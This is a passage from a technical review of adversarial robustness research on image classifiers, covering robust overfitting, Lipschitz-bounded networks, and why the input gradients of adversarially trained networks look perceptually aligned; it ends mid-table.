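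Bubeck and Sellke left open how this relates to robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for squared loss. Let R be the clean training loss, ρ the largest Euclidean length of a perturbation, and σ² the label noise, which no predictor can remove.

1. Moving an input by at most ρ changes the output of an L-Lipschitz function by at most Lρ.
2. The robust training loss is therefore at most (√R + Lρ)².
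3. The robust test loss is at least the clean test loss, which is at least σ².
4. The robust generalisation gap, measured in loss, is therefore at least σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

Suppose σ² is 0.04 and the network has fitted some of the noise, so that R is 0.01. The gap is at least 0.0175 if Lρ is 0.05, but the guaranteed gap falls to zero if Lρ is 0.1. Smoothness therefore does not protect a network from a robust gap once it has fitted noise. The smoother function has the larger guaranteed gap because it fits the noisy labels at the training points and stays close to them in the surrounding region.

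More and colleagues then turn this into a lower bound on L. Over all L-Lipschitz functions, the bound grows like n^(1/d), the same rate as in earlier results without an attack. When they consider only functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on ρ. As the amount of data goes to infinity, it approaches the condition Lρ ≥ σ − √R, whose right-hand side is 0.1 in the example.

These limits place almost no constraint on networks trained on photographs. With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.0035, barely above its value of 1 for a single image. The second limit applies only when n^(−1/d), multiplied by an unspecified constant, is small compared with the noise the network has fitted. For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 10³⁰⁷² images. The theory also requires noisy labels, does not describe training over time, and is presented without experiments.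 The gap formula in step 4 is the useful part because it shows why a smooth function can still overfit.

### Networks that cannot be steep

Some networks satisfy a slope limit by design. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer can move two inputs farther apart, so the whole network can't either. If the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by more than √2 · ε, no perturbation of Euclidean length up to ε can change the answer. For the common choice ε = 36/255, the required lead is about 0.2. The share of images that are classified correctly with this lead is the certified robust accuracy, which is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

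*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows that robustness can fail to carry over to new images even in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose slopes are bounded, so a very large gap between training and test robustness does not require steep slopes. Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional and a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without augmentation. Both fitted the training images robustly, and the fully connected one had almost perfect certified training accuracy even for perturbations of length 1, seven times the common budget. Both did much worse on test images at every perturbation size.

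A classifier with a slope limit can still memorize its training set because photographs are far apart. It can score each class by the negative of the distance from the input to the nearest training image of that class. These scores never have a slope above 1, and the classifier fits the training set perfectly just by looking up the nearest image. From the distances between CIFAR-10 images, Prach and Lampert estimate that at least 10³¹ training images would be needed for a typical test image to have one within a distance of about 1.

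They argue that the main obstacle is the amount of data, and illustrate this with an artificial problem. All but one of the inputs are +1 or −1, and the class is an arbitrary function of them. The last input is tiny, but its sign reveals the class. An ordinary classifier can predict the class from the last input alone. An attack can erase that input, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function one combination of the other inputs at a time. With 23 inputs there are about 4.2 million combinations, so with 50,000 training examples the expected robust accuracy of any learning method is below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

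CIFAR-10 is partly like this. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Leaving out the first 512 components removes 98% of the variation, but an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly from the rest. A 1-Lipschitz network reached only 9% certified accuracy on the same data, since small perturbations can erase such faint patterns. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variation. Without augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 97% certified training accuracy on these alone, but even an ordinary network classified only 43% of test images correctly from them. So features strong enough to survive an attack can distinguish training images without helping much to recognise new ones.

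### Is their test accuracy falling or merely low?

Prach and Lampert use the heading "Robust overfitting" for their memorisation experiment, but they plot accuracy at the end of training against perturbation size, so their results show a large gap, not a decline over time. In a separate experiment, they trained 1-Lipschitz networks for longer and longer on the same data, and test accuracy levelled off without falling. With augmentation, their convolutional network reached 93% certified accuracy on training images and 62% on test images, so underfitting does not explain why its test accuracy didn't fall. But each length of training was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so they could have missed a peak within a run.

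*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) compared the best and last epochs for four kinds of network with guaranteed slope limits. Certified test accuracy never fell by 0.5 points or more between the two, and the researchers concluded that robust overfitting was not an issue for these methods. They also trained the networks for different lengths of time. The table gives certified test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without generated images. SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net are evaluated at 8/255 under ℓ∞, and the largest versions of LOT and GloroNet at 36/255 under ℓ2.

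| Network | Shorter run | Longer run | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 34.25% (800 epochs) | 34.00% (1,600) | −0.25 |
| SortNet with dropout | 39.72% (3,000) | 39.05% (6,000) | −0.67 |
| SortNet without dropout | 37.44% (3,000) | 36.50% (6,000) | −0.94 |
| LOT | 64.53% (200) | 64.39% (600) | −0.14 |
| GloroNet | 65.09% (800) | 65.21% (2,400) | +0.12 |

Doubling the training time lowered SortNet's accuracy by up to one percentage point, but Altstidl and colleagues note that changing the random seed can shift the result by 0.5 to 1 point. A lack of data still limited the networks. With generated images, SortNet without dropout reached 41.78%.

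The small budget of 36/255 could explain why LOT and GloroNet show no fall, since robust overfitting is also weak at small budgets in ordinary adversarial training. It cannot explain the results for SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net, which use the same 8/255 as most experiments on robust overfitting. Those networks may not fit the training data closely enough to overfit. SortNet without dropout classified only about 69% of clean training images correctly, and Prach and Lampert remarked in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) that fitting the training data generally seems harder for such networks than generalising.

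On this evidence, the certified test accuracy of slope-limited networks is low rather than falling. Limiting the slope does not close the gap in accuracy between training and test images, but it might still prevent the late decline. The two networks that Prach and Lampert trained without augmentation would be the best ones to check, because they memorised their training images about as thoroughly as an overfitted PGD-trained network does. If their certified test accuracy rose and then fell during the 3,000 epochs, robust overfitting would not require a steep function.

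## Why can people read the input gradients of robust networks?

Adversarial training changes the pattern of the input gradient as well as its size. People draw the gradient as a picture called a saliency map, with one brightness value per pixel, to judge which parts of an image led a network to its answer. An ordinary network's saliency map usually looks like noise, while a robust network's looks more like a sketch of the object.

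In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained small convolutional networks to recognize digits and letters, with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, a method from 1992. The gradients became smoother and easier to interpret. Adversarial training had only a slight effect in their experiments, perhaps because they used one-step FGSM and gave clean images half the weight in the loss. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported a much clearer effect in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), where the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people find relevant. According to *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, the gradients of robust networks with different designs look alike, while those of ordinary networks resemble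 neither one another nor the image.

Readable gradients can also be a privacy risk. An attacker can reconstruct a person's face from a face-recognition network by following its gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that in adversarially trained networks, these gradients trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face, and that more robust networks leak more information.

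Much of the evidence consists of pictures that researchers inspected themselves. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that a proper test of human alignment would need human subjects and a precise definition of alignment.

### Three observations with one name

Researchers call these gradients "perceptually aligned", but they have used the term loosely. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, separated three observations about robust networks:

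- the gradient highlights the parts of an image that matter for its class;
- repeated steps along the gradient of a class score turn an image into one of that class;
- averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image gives a sharper saliency map.

Generating images by following the gradient demands more of a network than highlighting. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used one adversarially trained classifier to create images, fill in missing parts and sharpen low-resolution pictures, simply by raising class scores. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, then asked whether this requires adversarial training. They tried randomised smoothing, which makes a network f more robust by averaging its output over random noise ν:

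f̂(x) = E[f(x + ν)], with ν drawn from N(0, σ²I)

They smoothed an ImageNet network with σ = 0.5, estimated each gradient from 20 noise samples, and changed photographs by an ℓ2 distance of up to 40 to raise the score of a chosen class. The photographs took on features of that class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, whereas with an ordinary network they only became grainy. The smoothed network's images often lacked overall coherence. One "solar dish", for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. Less smoothing scattered the features across the image. A distance of 40 is about 13 times the likely ℓ2 budget in the ImageNet experiments by Rice and colleagues, so in an adversarially trained network this effect depends on how the network behaves far outside the region where training makes it robust.

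Ross and Doshi-Velez had already asked 11 people to judge such changes. They altered images of digits until a network classified them as a chosen target digit. On MNIST, people preferred the target digit for 16.4% of the images made against networks trained with the gradient penalty, compared with 2.0% for ordinary networks. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study was small and did not include adversarially trained networks.

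Averaging gradients over noisy copies is a method that Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in *SmoothGrad* (2017). They found that adding noise during training also sharpened the maps, and that doing both worked best. The method is closely related to randomised smoothing, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average:

∇f̂(x) = E[∇f(x + ν)]

A SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network's output is therefore the gradient of a different, smoother function. That explains why it can look like the gradient of a robust network, but Ross and Doshi-Velez warn that smoothing can also hide a network's real sensitivity to background pixels.

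### Directions on and off the image manifold

Researchers often model photographs as points on a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A small change along the surface, such as turning a head slightly, produces another plausible photograph. Most other changes lead off the surface and just add something like noise.

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, used this model to study attacked images. They trained a generative network to find the nearest plausible image and measured how far each attacked image was from it. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, attacks on robust networks left images closer to the manifold than attacks on ordinary networks did, and training with a larger budget brought them closer still. They conjecture that an ordinary network's decision boundary tilts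 towards directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt.

Srinivas and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem. Let f be the score of one class, g its gradient at an image x, and P the projection onto the directions that stay on the manifold at x. Random noise u then has an on-manifold part, Pu, and an off-manifold part, u_off = u − Pu. They define two properties:

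- f is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ;
- its gradient is aligned with the manifold to degree ρ if ‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ.

The first ratio is the network's response to only the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by its response to all of the noise. The second is the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold component. The theorem is that the two ratios are equal in the limit as the noise shrinks to zero.

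1. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g·u.
2. If each entry of u has variance σ², the average of (g·u)² is σ²‖g‖².
3. For the off-manifold part alone, the average is σ²‖g − Pg‖².
4. Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves the alignment ratio.

For example, suppose a linear function has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Every data point lies on the horizontal axis, so x₂ is always 0, and the class depends on the sign of x₁. The vertical direction is then off the manifold.

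| Function | Mean squared response to all noise | Response to vertical noise only | Both ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 9x₂ | 90σ² | 81σ² | 0.90 |
| 3x₁ + 3x₂ | 18σ² | 9σ² | 0.50 |
| 3x₁ + x₂ | 10σ² | σ² | 0.10 |

All three functions give exactly the same scores on the data, so they have the same clean accuracy. But the gradient of the first function, (3, 9), points mostly away from the data, while that of the last, (3, 1), points mostly along it. The ratios are equal for noise of any size when the function is linear, but for a network and a curved manifold they stop being equal as the noise grows. This happens at smaller noise levels where the manifold bends more.

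### Why would robust training remove off-manifold sensitivity?

The theorem relates two properties of any function, but it does not show that robust networks have either of them. Attacks and gradient penalties treat all directions alike, so it isn't obvious why they should favour the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues explain it by separating a gradient penalty into two parts:

loss + λ‖g‖² = (loss + λ‖Pg‖²) + λ‖g − Pg‖²

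The training images all lie on the manifold, so the loss depends only on how the function behaves there. Reducing the off-manifold gradient therefore doesn't affect the fit, but reducing the on-manifold gradient makes the labels harder to fit. In the two-input example, the penalty can shrink the weight on x₂ to zero without changing any score on the data, but shrinking the weight on x₁ lowers the scores that separate the classes. More generally, the weights of a linear model trained with weight decay always end up as a weighted sum of its training inputs, so its gradient lies in the directions the data occupy.

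The argument fits linear models well, but a network's behaviour on the manifold and its behaviour off it depend on the same weights, so changing one may change the other. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for networks.

### Signal and distractor

A gradient can stay on the manifold without being useful, since changing the grass behind a dog into sand also gives a plausible photograph. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, whose distribution is the same for every class. They mark the signal pixels with a mask, choosing the one with the fewest pixels.

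They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives every class its true probability and is the best classifier possible. The gradient of its log-probability for class i is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

where p(x | i) is the probability density of image x among images of class i. Suppose the classes are cats and dogs, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. If brightening a background pixel changes the log-density at a rate of 0.4 for both classes, the gradient there is 0.4 − (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0. For a pixel on an ear, the rates might be 0.5 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, which gives 0.5 − (0.35 − 0.09) = 0.24. The background cancels and the ear remains. From this cancellation they conclude that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the "signal manifold", and they propose that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly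 when they do.

The cancellation requires a stronger assumption than their definition of a distractor. Suppose the lighting brightens the animal and its background equally, and the class depends on the actual darkness of the animal's fur. The background alone contains no information about the class, so it counts as a distractor. But the best classifier uses it to correct for the lighting, so its gradient there is nonzero. The theorem holds if the background is still uninformative about the class when the animal is also visible.

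Some datasets have no distractor. In MNIST the background is blank, and in large datasets with varied classes, backgrounds often help predict the class. Even a perfect classifier could then have a gradient that covers most of the image.

### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model

Nobody has a Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, so Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model as a substitute. Such a model contains a denoiser D that estimates the clean version of a noisy image. From it one can compute the score, which here means the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data:

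∇ log p(x) ≈ (D(x, σ) − x)/σ²

If the denoiser would change a pixel's value from 0.60 to 0.55, that pixel's score is −0.2 at σ = 0.5. They measured the similarity between the picture formed by the pixels' scores and a classifier's gradient with LPIPS, which compares how another network responds to the two pictures and agrees fairly well with human judgement.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, including ℓ2 adversarial training, gradient penalties and training with noise, each at many strengths. To separate the two kinds of sensitivity, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. Then they moved each image a fixed distance in a random direction, either along the estimated manifold or at right angles to it, and measured how much the output changed. As robust training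 got stronger, the networks passed through three regimes.

| Regime | Response off the manifold | Response on the manifold | Clean accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Larger than on it, but shrinking | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Smaller than on it | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Small | Shrinking | Falls steeply | Falling |

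The pattern was much the same for every kind of robust training. Similarity also rose and then fell on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. More robustness therefore makes gradients more readable only up to a point. Beyond that point, the network stops responding even to changes that matter for the class.

A network can be less sensitive off the manifold than on it and still have a gradient that points mostly off it, so the table does not show that the gradients of Bayes-aligned networks lie mostly on the manifold. On CIFAR-10, pixel space has 3,072 dimensions, and 2,944 of them lead off a 128-dimensional manifold. If a network responded equally to small random steps along the manifold and off it, about 96% of its gradient's squared length would come from directions off the manifold. For that share to fall to half, the response along the manifold would have to be almost five times as large as the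 response off it.

The diffusion score is also an imperfect standard because it describes the whole image, including the distractor. A gradient that was zero everywhere in the background, which is ideal according to the theory, would be less similar to the score as a result. Srinivas and colleagues also chose the noise level at which the score looked best. To test the signal more directly, they placed the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit as a distractor and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

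### Why a per-pixel budget gives sparse gradients

Saliency maps of adversarially trained networks are also often sparse, with large values at a few pixels and values near zero elsewhere. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* by deriving the penalty that adversarial training effectively puts on the input gradient.

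Take a classifier f with outputs between 0 and 1, two classes labelled 0 and 1, and the loss |f(x) − y|. For an image of class 0, the attack raises the output as far as it can. If f is 0.20 on the clean image and at most 0.35 within the budget, the adversarial loss is 0.35, which is the clean loss of 0.20 plus a rise of 0.15. Averaged over all images, the rise equals ε times the total variation

TV_ε(f) = average of (max f − f(x))/ε for class 0, or (f(x) − min f)/ε for class 1

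with the maximum and minimum taken over the perturbation budget around x. As ε shrinks, this approaches the average size of the gradient, measured by the ℓ1 norm for a per-pixel budget and by the Euclidean norm for a Euclidean one.

Penalising the ℓ1 norm favours gradients with a few large entries. Suppose two pixels differ between the classes by 1.0 and 0.9, and a linear score must differ by 1.

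| Weights on the two pixels | Difference in score | ℓ1 norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |

An attack with a per-pixel budget can change both pixels by the full ε, so a classifier that uses the second pixel gives the attack another way to move the score. The ℓ1 norm is therefore lowest when the classifier relies on the better pixel alone. With a Euclidean budget, the attack has to divide its budget between the pixels, and spreading the weights makes the classifier more robust.

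The theorem by Lunk and colleagues covers two-layer ReLU networks. As the number of images and the width grow, and ε and the weight decay shrink together, some sequence of trained networks approaches a best possible classifier. Among all such classifiers, it has the lowest sum of the average gradient norm and a measure of complexity. The gradient norm is averaged over images, so many images may have a gradient of nearly zero, while those near the decision boundary have a sparse one.

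Their experiments with deeper networks are consistent with this. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, larger ℓ∞ budgets led to gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and a larger share of entries below a given threshold. That share is weak evidence of sparsity by itself, since it also rises when every entry shrinks equally. But the Hoyer index, which ignores overall size, rose too. It did not rise with ℓ2 adversarial training or stronger weight decay, which fits the idea that the per-pixel budget is responsible. In 2019, Kim and colleagues had also found that ℓ∞ training gave sparse, broken-up maps, while ℓ2 training gave smoother, less sparse ones.

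The theorem's assumptions differ greatly from the usual training at ε = 8/255. It assumes that ε goes to zero as the number of images n grows, but slowly enough that log^(3/2)(n)/(ε√n) also goes to zero. With ε = n^(−1/3), which the paper suggests, this quantity is about 5.9 for 50,000 images and falls to 0.1 only at around 10²¹ images. The theorem also uses a variant of the training objective that matches ordinary adversarial training only for certain losses, which don't include cross-entropy.

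Sparsity alone doesn't make a gradient readable, because a few isolated pixels can be as hard to interpret as noise. It isn't necessary either, since networks with an ℓ2 budget had well-aligned gradients in the experiments by Srinivas and colleagues. The total-variation penalty seems to explain why some gradients are sparse, but off-manifold robustness is a better candidate for why they resemble the image.

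### Do readable gradients highlight useful pixels?

A saliency map can be easy to read without showing what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues cite Guided Backpropagation, an older method that produces sharp maps largely by recovering parts of the image, regardless of the network's decision.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses a measure called DiffROAR to test whether pixels with larger gradients carry more information about the class.

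1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set the rest to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

If the new networks reach 70% with the top pixels and 75% with the bottom ones, DiffROAR is −5 points, which means the gradient ranks the pixels worse than chance. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40%. The gradients of simpler, fully connected networks did better on SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST they were mostly no better than a random ranking. Adversarially trained networks had positive values on all four datasets, and the values rose with the perturbation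 budget used in training.

Retraining on masked images ensures that a network doesn't fail on them merely because they are unfamiliar. But the mask itself can reveal the class. If a robust network's largest gradients follow the outline of a horse, the remaining pixels form the shape of a horse, and a new network could recognise that shape without using the pixels' colours. This may explain part of robust networks' advantage. DiffROAR also measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which is not necessarily what the original network used.

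### Where the gradient points when the signal moves

Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels were relevant. Each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square pattern. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the input gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

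Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also shows where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, ordinary networks highlighted only the digit, as predicted. They also proved that leakage can occur in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In their model, each input has the signal in one of several possible blocks, and the other blocks contain only noise. At least one classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient of the same size in every block where the signal could appear, and zero in the rest.

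A small example shows why robust training could stop the leakage. Suppose the signal is +1 or −1 at one of five positions, with zeros at the other four. An ordinary classifier can add up the five values, so its gradient is 1 at every position, whichever one holds the signal. An attack that changes each value by 0.35 can lower the sum for a positive example by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, from 1 to −0.75, and the classifier fails. A robust classifier can first shrink each value toward zero by 0.35, setting anything smaller to zero, and then add them up. Under attack, the signal still contributes at least 1 − 0.35 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the other positions contribute nothing. Since this classifier ignores small changes where there is no signal, its gradient is nonzero only at the signal. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the gradients of networks trained against perturbations of 0.35 on data of this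 kind also highlighted only the signal.

The ordinary gradient is correct in this example, since raising the value at an empty position would change the sum. But it shows how the output would respond to a small change, not which parts of the present image produced the output. For the robust classifier, the parts that would change the output are nearly the same as the parts that produced it, and this may be the best argument for trusting its saliency maps.

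### Accuracy and stability

Kim and colleagues found that more faithful gradients came with lower clean accuracy. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with many budgets and scored the gradients with two tests. In the first, they removed the pixels with the highest gradient values and retrained, so a larger loss of accuracy meant a better ranking. In the second, they removed the pixels with the lowest values, so a smaller loss was better. Both scores generally rose with the training budget while clean accuracy fell. The exception was the plain gradient from ℓ2 training in the second test. Multiplying the gradient by the image gave better scores than the gradient alone.

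These results do not prove that readable gradients reduce accuracy, because the budget affects both. In experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, the gradients at first became more similar to the diffusion score while accuracy stayed high. Accuracy fell steeply only once training also suppressed changes along the manifold.

An explanation should also stay much the same when the image hardly changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, connect this to curvature. For a one-layer score f(x) = H(w·x), they show that

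‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

so the gradient changes slowly if the function has little curvature. Adversarial training lowers curvature, and in their experiments it did make saliency maps more stable when they added noise to the image. But it worsened a measure called relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map φ with the change in the network's scores z:

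ROS = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′))/φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

The division in the numerator is entry by entry, and x′ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class. A lower ROS is better. The table compares plain gradient maps under ordinary and adversarial training. The Gini index measures sparsity, and the ROAD score measures how much the network's performance drops when the highlighted pixels are replaced.

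| Dataset | Gini index (higher is sparser) | ROS (lower is better) | ROAD score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

Faithfulness as measured by ROAD hardly changed, so these results are much weaker evidence than DiffROAR's that robust gradients are more faithful. ROAD keeps the original network unchanged and fills in the removed pixels from their surroundings, which makes the mask's shape less likely to reveal the class.

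The rise in ROS may have little to do with the maps. ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the network's scores, and robust networks are trained so that their scores change less. If the map changes by 20% in both networks, but the scores change by 0.4 in the ordinary one and 0.1 in the robust one, ROS is 0.5 for the ordinary network and 2 for the robust one. Sparse maps also raise ROS, because dividing by entries close to zero greatly magnifies small changes. Bhusal and colleagues lowered ROS again by adding a layer that blurs the network's internal features, to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST but only to 2.54 on CIFAR-10.

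They also showed the maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which network each map came from. The students rated how well each map explained the network's decision on a scale from 1 to 5. Maps from ordinary training scored 2.08, those from adversarial training 2.99, and those from adversarial training with blurring 3.33. Trust in the classification rose from 2.02 with ordinary training to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 when blurring was added. Some students described the adversarially trained maps as sharp but incomplete. The ratings confirm that people find robust gradients easier to read, but the students had no way to check whether a map was right. A better test of faithfulness would be to have people use the map to predict how the network's answer changes when part of the image is covered.

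## Do input gradients lose their meaning when robust accuracy falls?

Almost everything known about readable gradients comes from comparing finished networks, usually a robust one with an ordinary one. Robust overfitting happens within a single training run, and even the last checkpoint is far more robust than an ordinary network. No published study seems to have measured how the alignment, sparsity or faithfulness of input gradients changes between checkpoints as robust test accuracy falls, so the idea that gradients lose their meaning during the fall is an inference.

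Input gradients are better documented in catastrophic overfitting than in robust overfitting. A picture of an FGSM perturbation shows the signs of the loss gradient. In one-step training by Li and colleagues, the perturbation at epoch 20 altered specific parts of the image, but by epoch 30 it looked like random noise. Robust overfitting is slower and much milder, and the multi-step attack keeps working, so the gradients need not change in the same way.

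### Heat maps at the best and last checkpoints

Wei and colleagues compared heat maps from the best and last checkpoints of one run. They chose images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack but the last one did not, and mapped the regions that supported the correct class. For a picture of a car, the best checkpoint's map covered most of the car, including a wheel, while the last checkpoint's map covered only the roof. In the other examples, the map shrank to a horse's mane, a frog's eyes, a bird's feathers or a deer's antlers.

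The maps come from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at an inner layer and not at the input. It works as follows.

1. Choose a layer, usually the last convolutional one. Let F_k(u) be the strength of feature k at position u.
2. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each F_k(u), and average it over all positions. This gives one weight a_k per feature.
3. At every position, add up a_k F_k(u) over the features, and set negative sums to zero.

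ResNets average each feature over the image and then apply a linear layer. At the last convolutional layer, a_k is therefore the linear layer's weight for feature k divided by the number of positions, and it is the same for every image. The map shows where the features are strong, but not how a small change to a pixel would alter them, which is what the input gradient measures. Two networks could therefore have identical heat maps and very different input gradients. The map is also coarse, because the last convolutional layer of a PreActResNet-18 has only 4 by 4 positions for a CIFAR-10 image.

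If Wei and colleagues used this layer, their heat maps are not independent evidence that the network loses features shared between classes, because the maps and their similarity score use the same feature contributions to a class score. The similarity score compares each feature's contribution averaged over positions, while the heat map adds up the contributions over features.

The choice of images is also a problem. The last checkpoint misclassified every image shown, so it probably detected little evidence for the correct class, and we would expect its maps to be small. A useful comparison would be images that only the last checkpoint classifies correctly. If the best checkpoint's maps are narrower on those images, the narrowing comes from how the images were selected, not from robust overfitting.

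### What the perturbations contain

PGD follows the signs of the input gradient, so its perturbations partly reflect the gradient's direction. Wang and colleagues used them for what may be the closest thing to a direct measurement. They attacked test images using checkpoints from after robust accuracy began to fall, and kept the perturbed images that each checkpoint misclassified. They then counted how often the network from epoch 60 assigned these images to the same wrong class. This happened less often as robust overfitting got worse, which suggests that late attacks succeed with fewer features of the wrong class. Under ReBAT, their method that nearly eliminates the fall in robust accuracy, attacks still had to add many such features.

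But perturbations generally work less well on a network other than the one they were computed on, and a network changes more the longer it trains. Perturbations from later checkpoints could therefore work less well on the epoch-60 network simply because those checkpoints differ more from it. The comparison with ReBAT only partly removes this problem, since ReBAT also changes how the weights develop. It would be better to test the perturbations on a separately trained robust network, which has no special relation to any of the checkpoints.

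Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that gradients remain informative long after the peak. They attacked training images at epochs 60 and 1,000, with twice the usual budget, and kept the images that the network misclassified. They labelled each image with the wrong class the network had predicted, then continued with ordinary training from the same checkpoint. In both cases, the network then classified more than 55% of unperturbed test images correctly. With random labels, accuracy dropped to about 10%. So even at epoch 1,000, the perturbations contained patterns typical of the wrong class, though not necessarily ones that people would recognise.

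### A gap in energy between clean and attacked images

Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, followed a related quantity through the fall. They treat a classifier as an implicit model of which images are typical, and define the energy of an image as

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(z_k(x))

where z_k is the score of class k. Lower energy means that the image is more typical according to the network. The negative gradient of the energy is Σₖ p_k ∇z_k, the average of the class-score gradients weighted by the class probabilities.

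At each epoch, they subtracted the energy of the attacked training images from that of the clean ones. With PGD training, the difference stayed near zero at first and then fell steeply as robust test error rose. With TRADES, it hardly changed. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025), adds a penalty on this difference and reports that the penalty reduces both robust and catastrophic overfitting.

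The energy difference depends on the size of the gradient, its direction and the network's confidence. Suppose an attack lowers the correct class's score by 2 and raises the only other class's score by 2. If the scores start at 6 and 0, the energy difference is −1.88. If they start at 1 and 0, it is +0.74. The attack changes the scores by the same amount in both cases, so the difference could fall just because the network becomes more confident about its training images. TRADES also overfits when it runs for longer, which makes the contrast with it less clear than it looks. In the 200-epoch runs by Wang and colleagues, the accuracy of a Wide ResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES fell from 52.76% to 45.62% under AutoAttack.

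### Training networks to have aligned gradients

Experiments that change the gradients directly can test whether alignment affects robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks on clean images only, with the loss

L(x, y) + λ Σ_c [1 − cos(∇ₓz_c(x), g(x, c))]

where g(x, c) is a target gradient for class c. The cosine compares directions and ignores length, so the extra term does not directly penalise steep gradients.

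They tried four sources of target gradients. Three point from the image towards a representative of class c: one arbitrary training image, the average of all training images in the class, or the image's nearest neighbour in a sample from the class. The fourth uses a diffusion model that can take the class into account or ignore it. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)

and the model estimates both terms on the right for slightly noisy images. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

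| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
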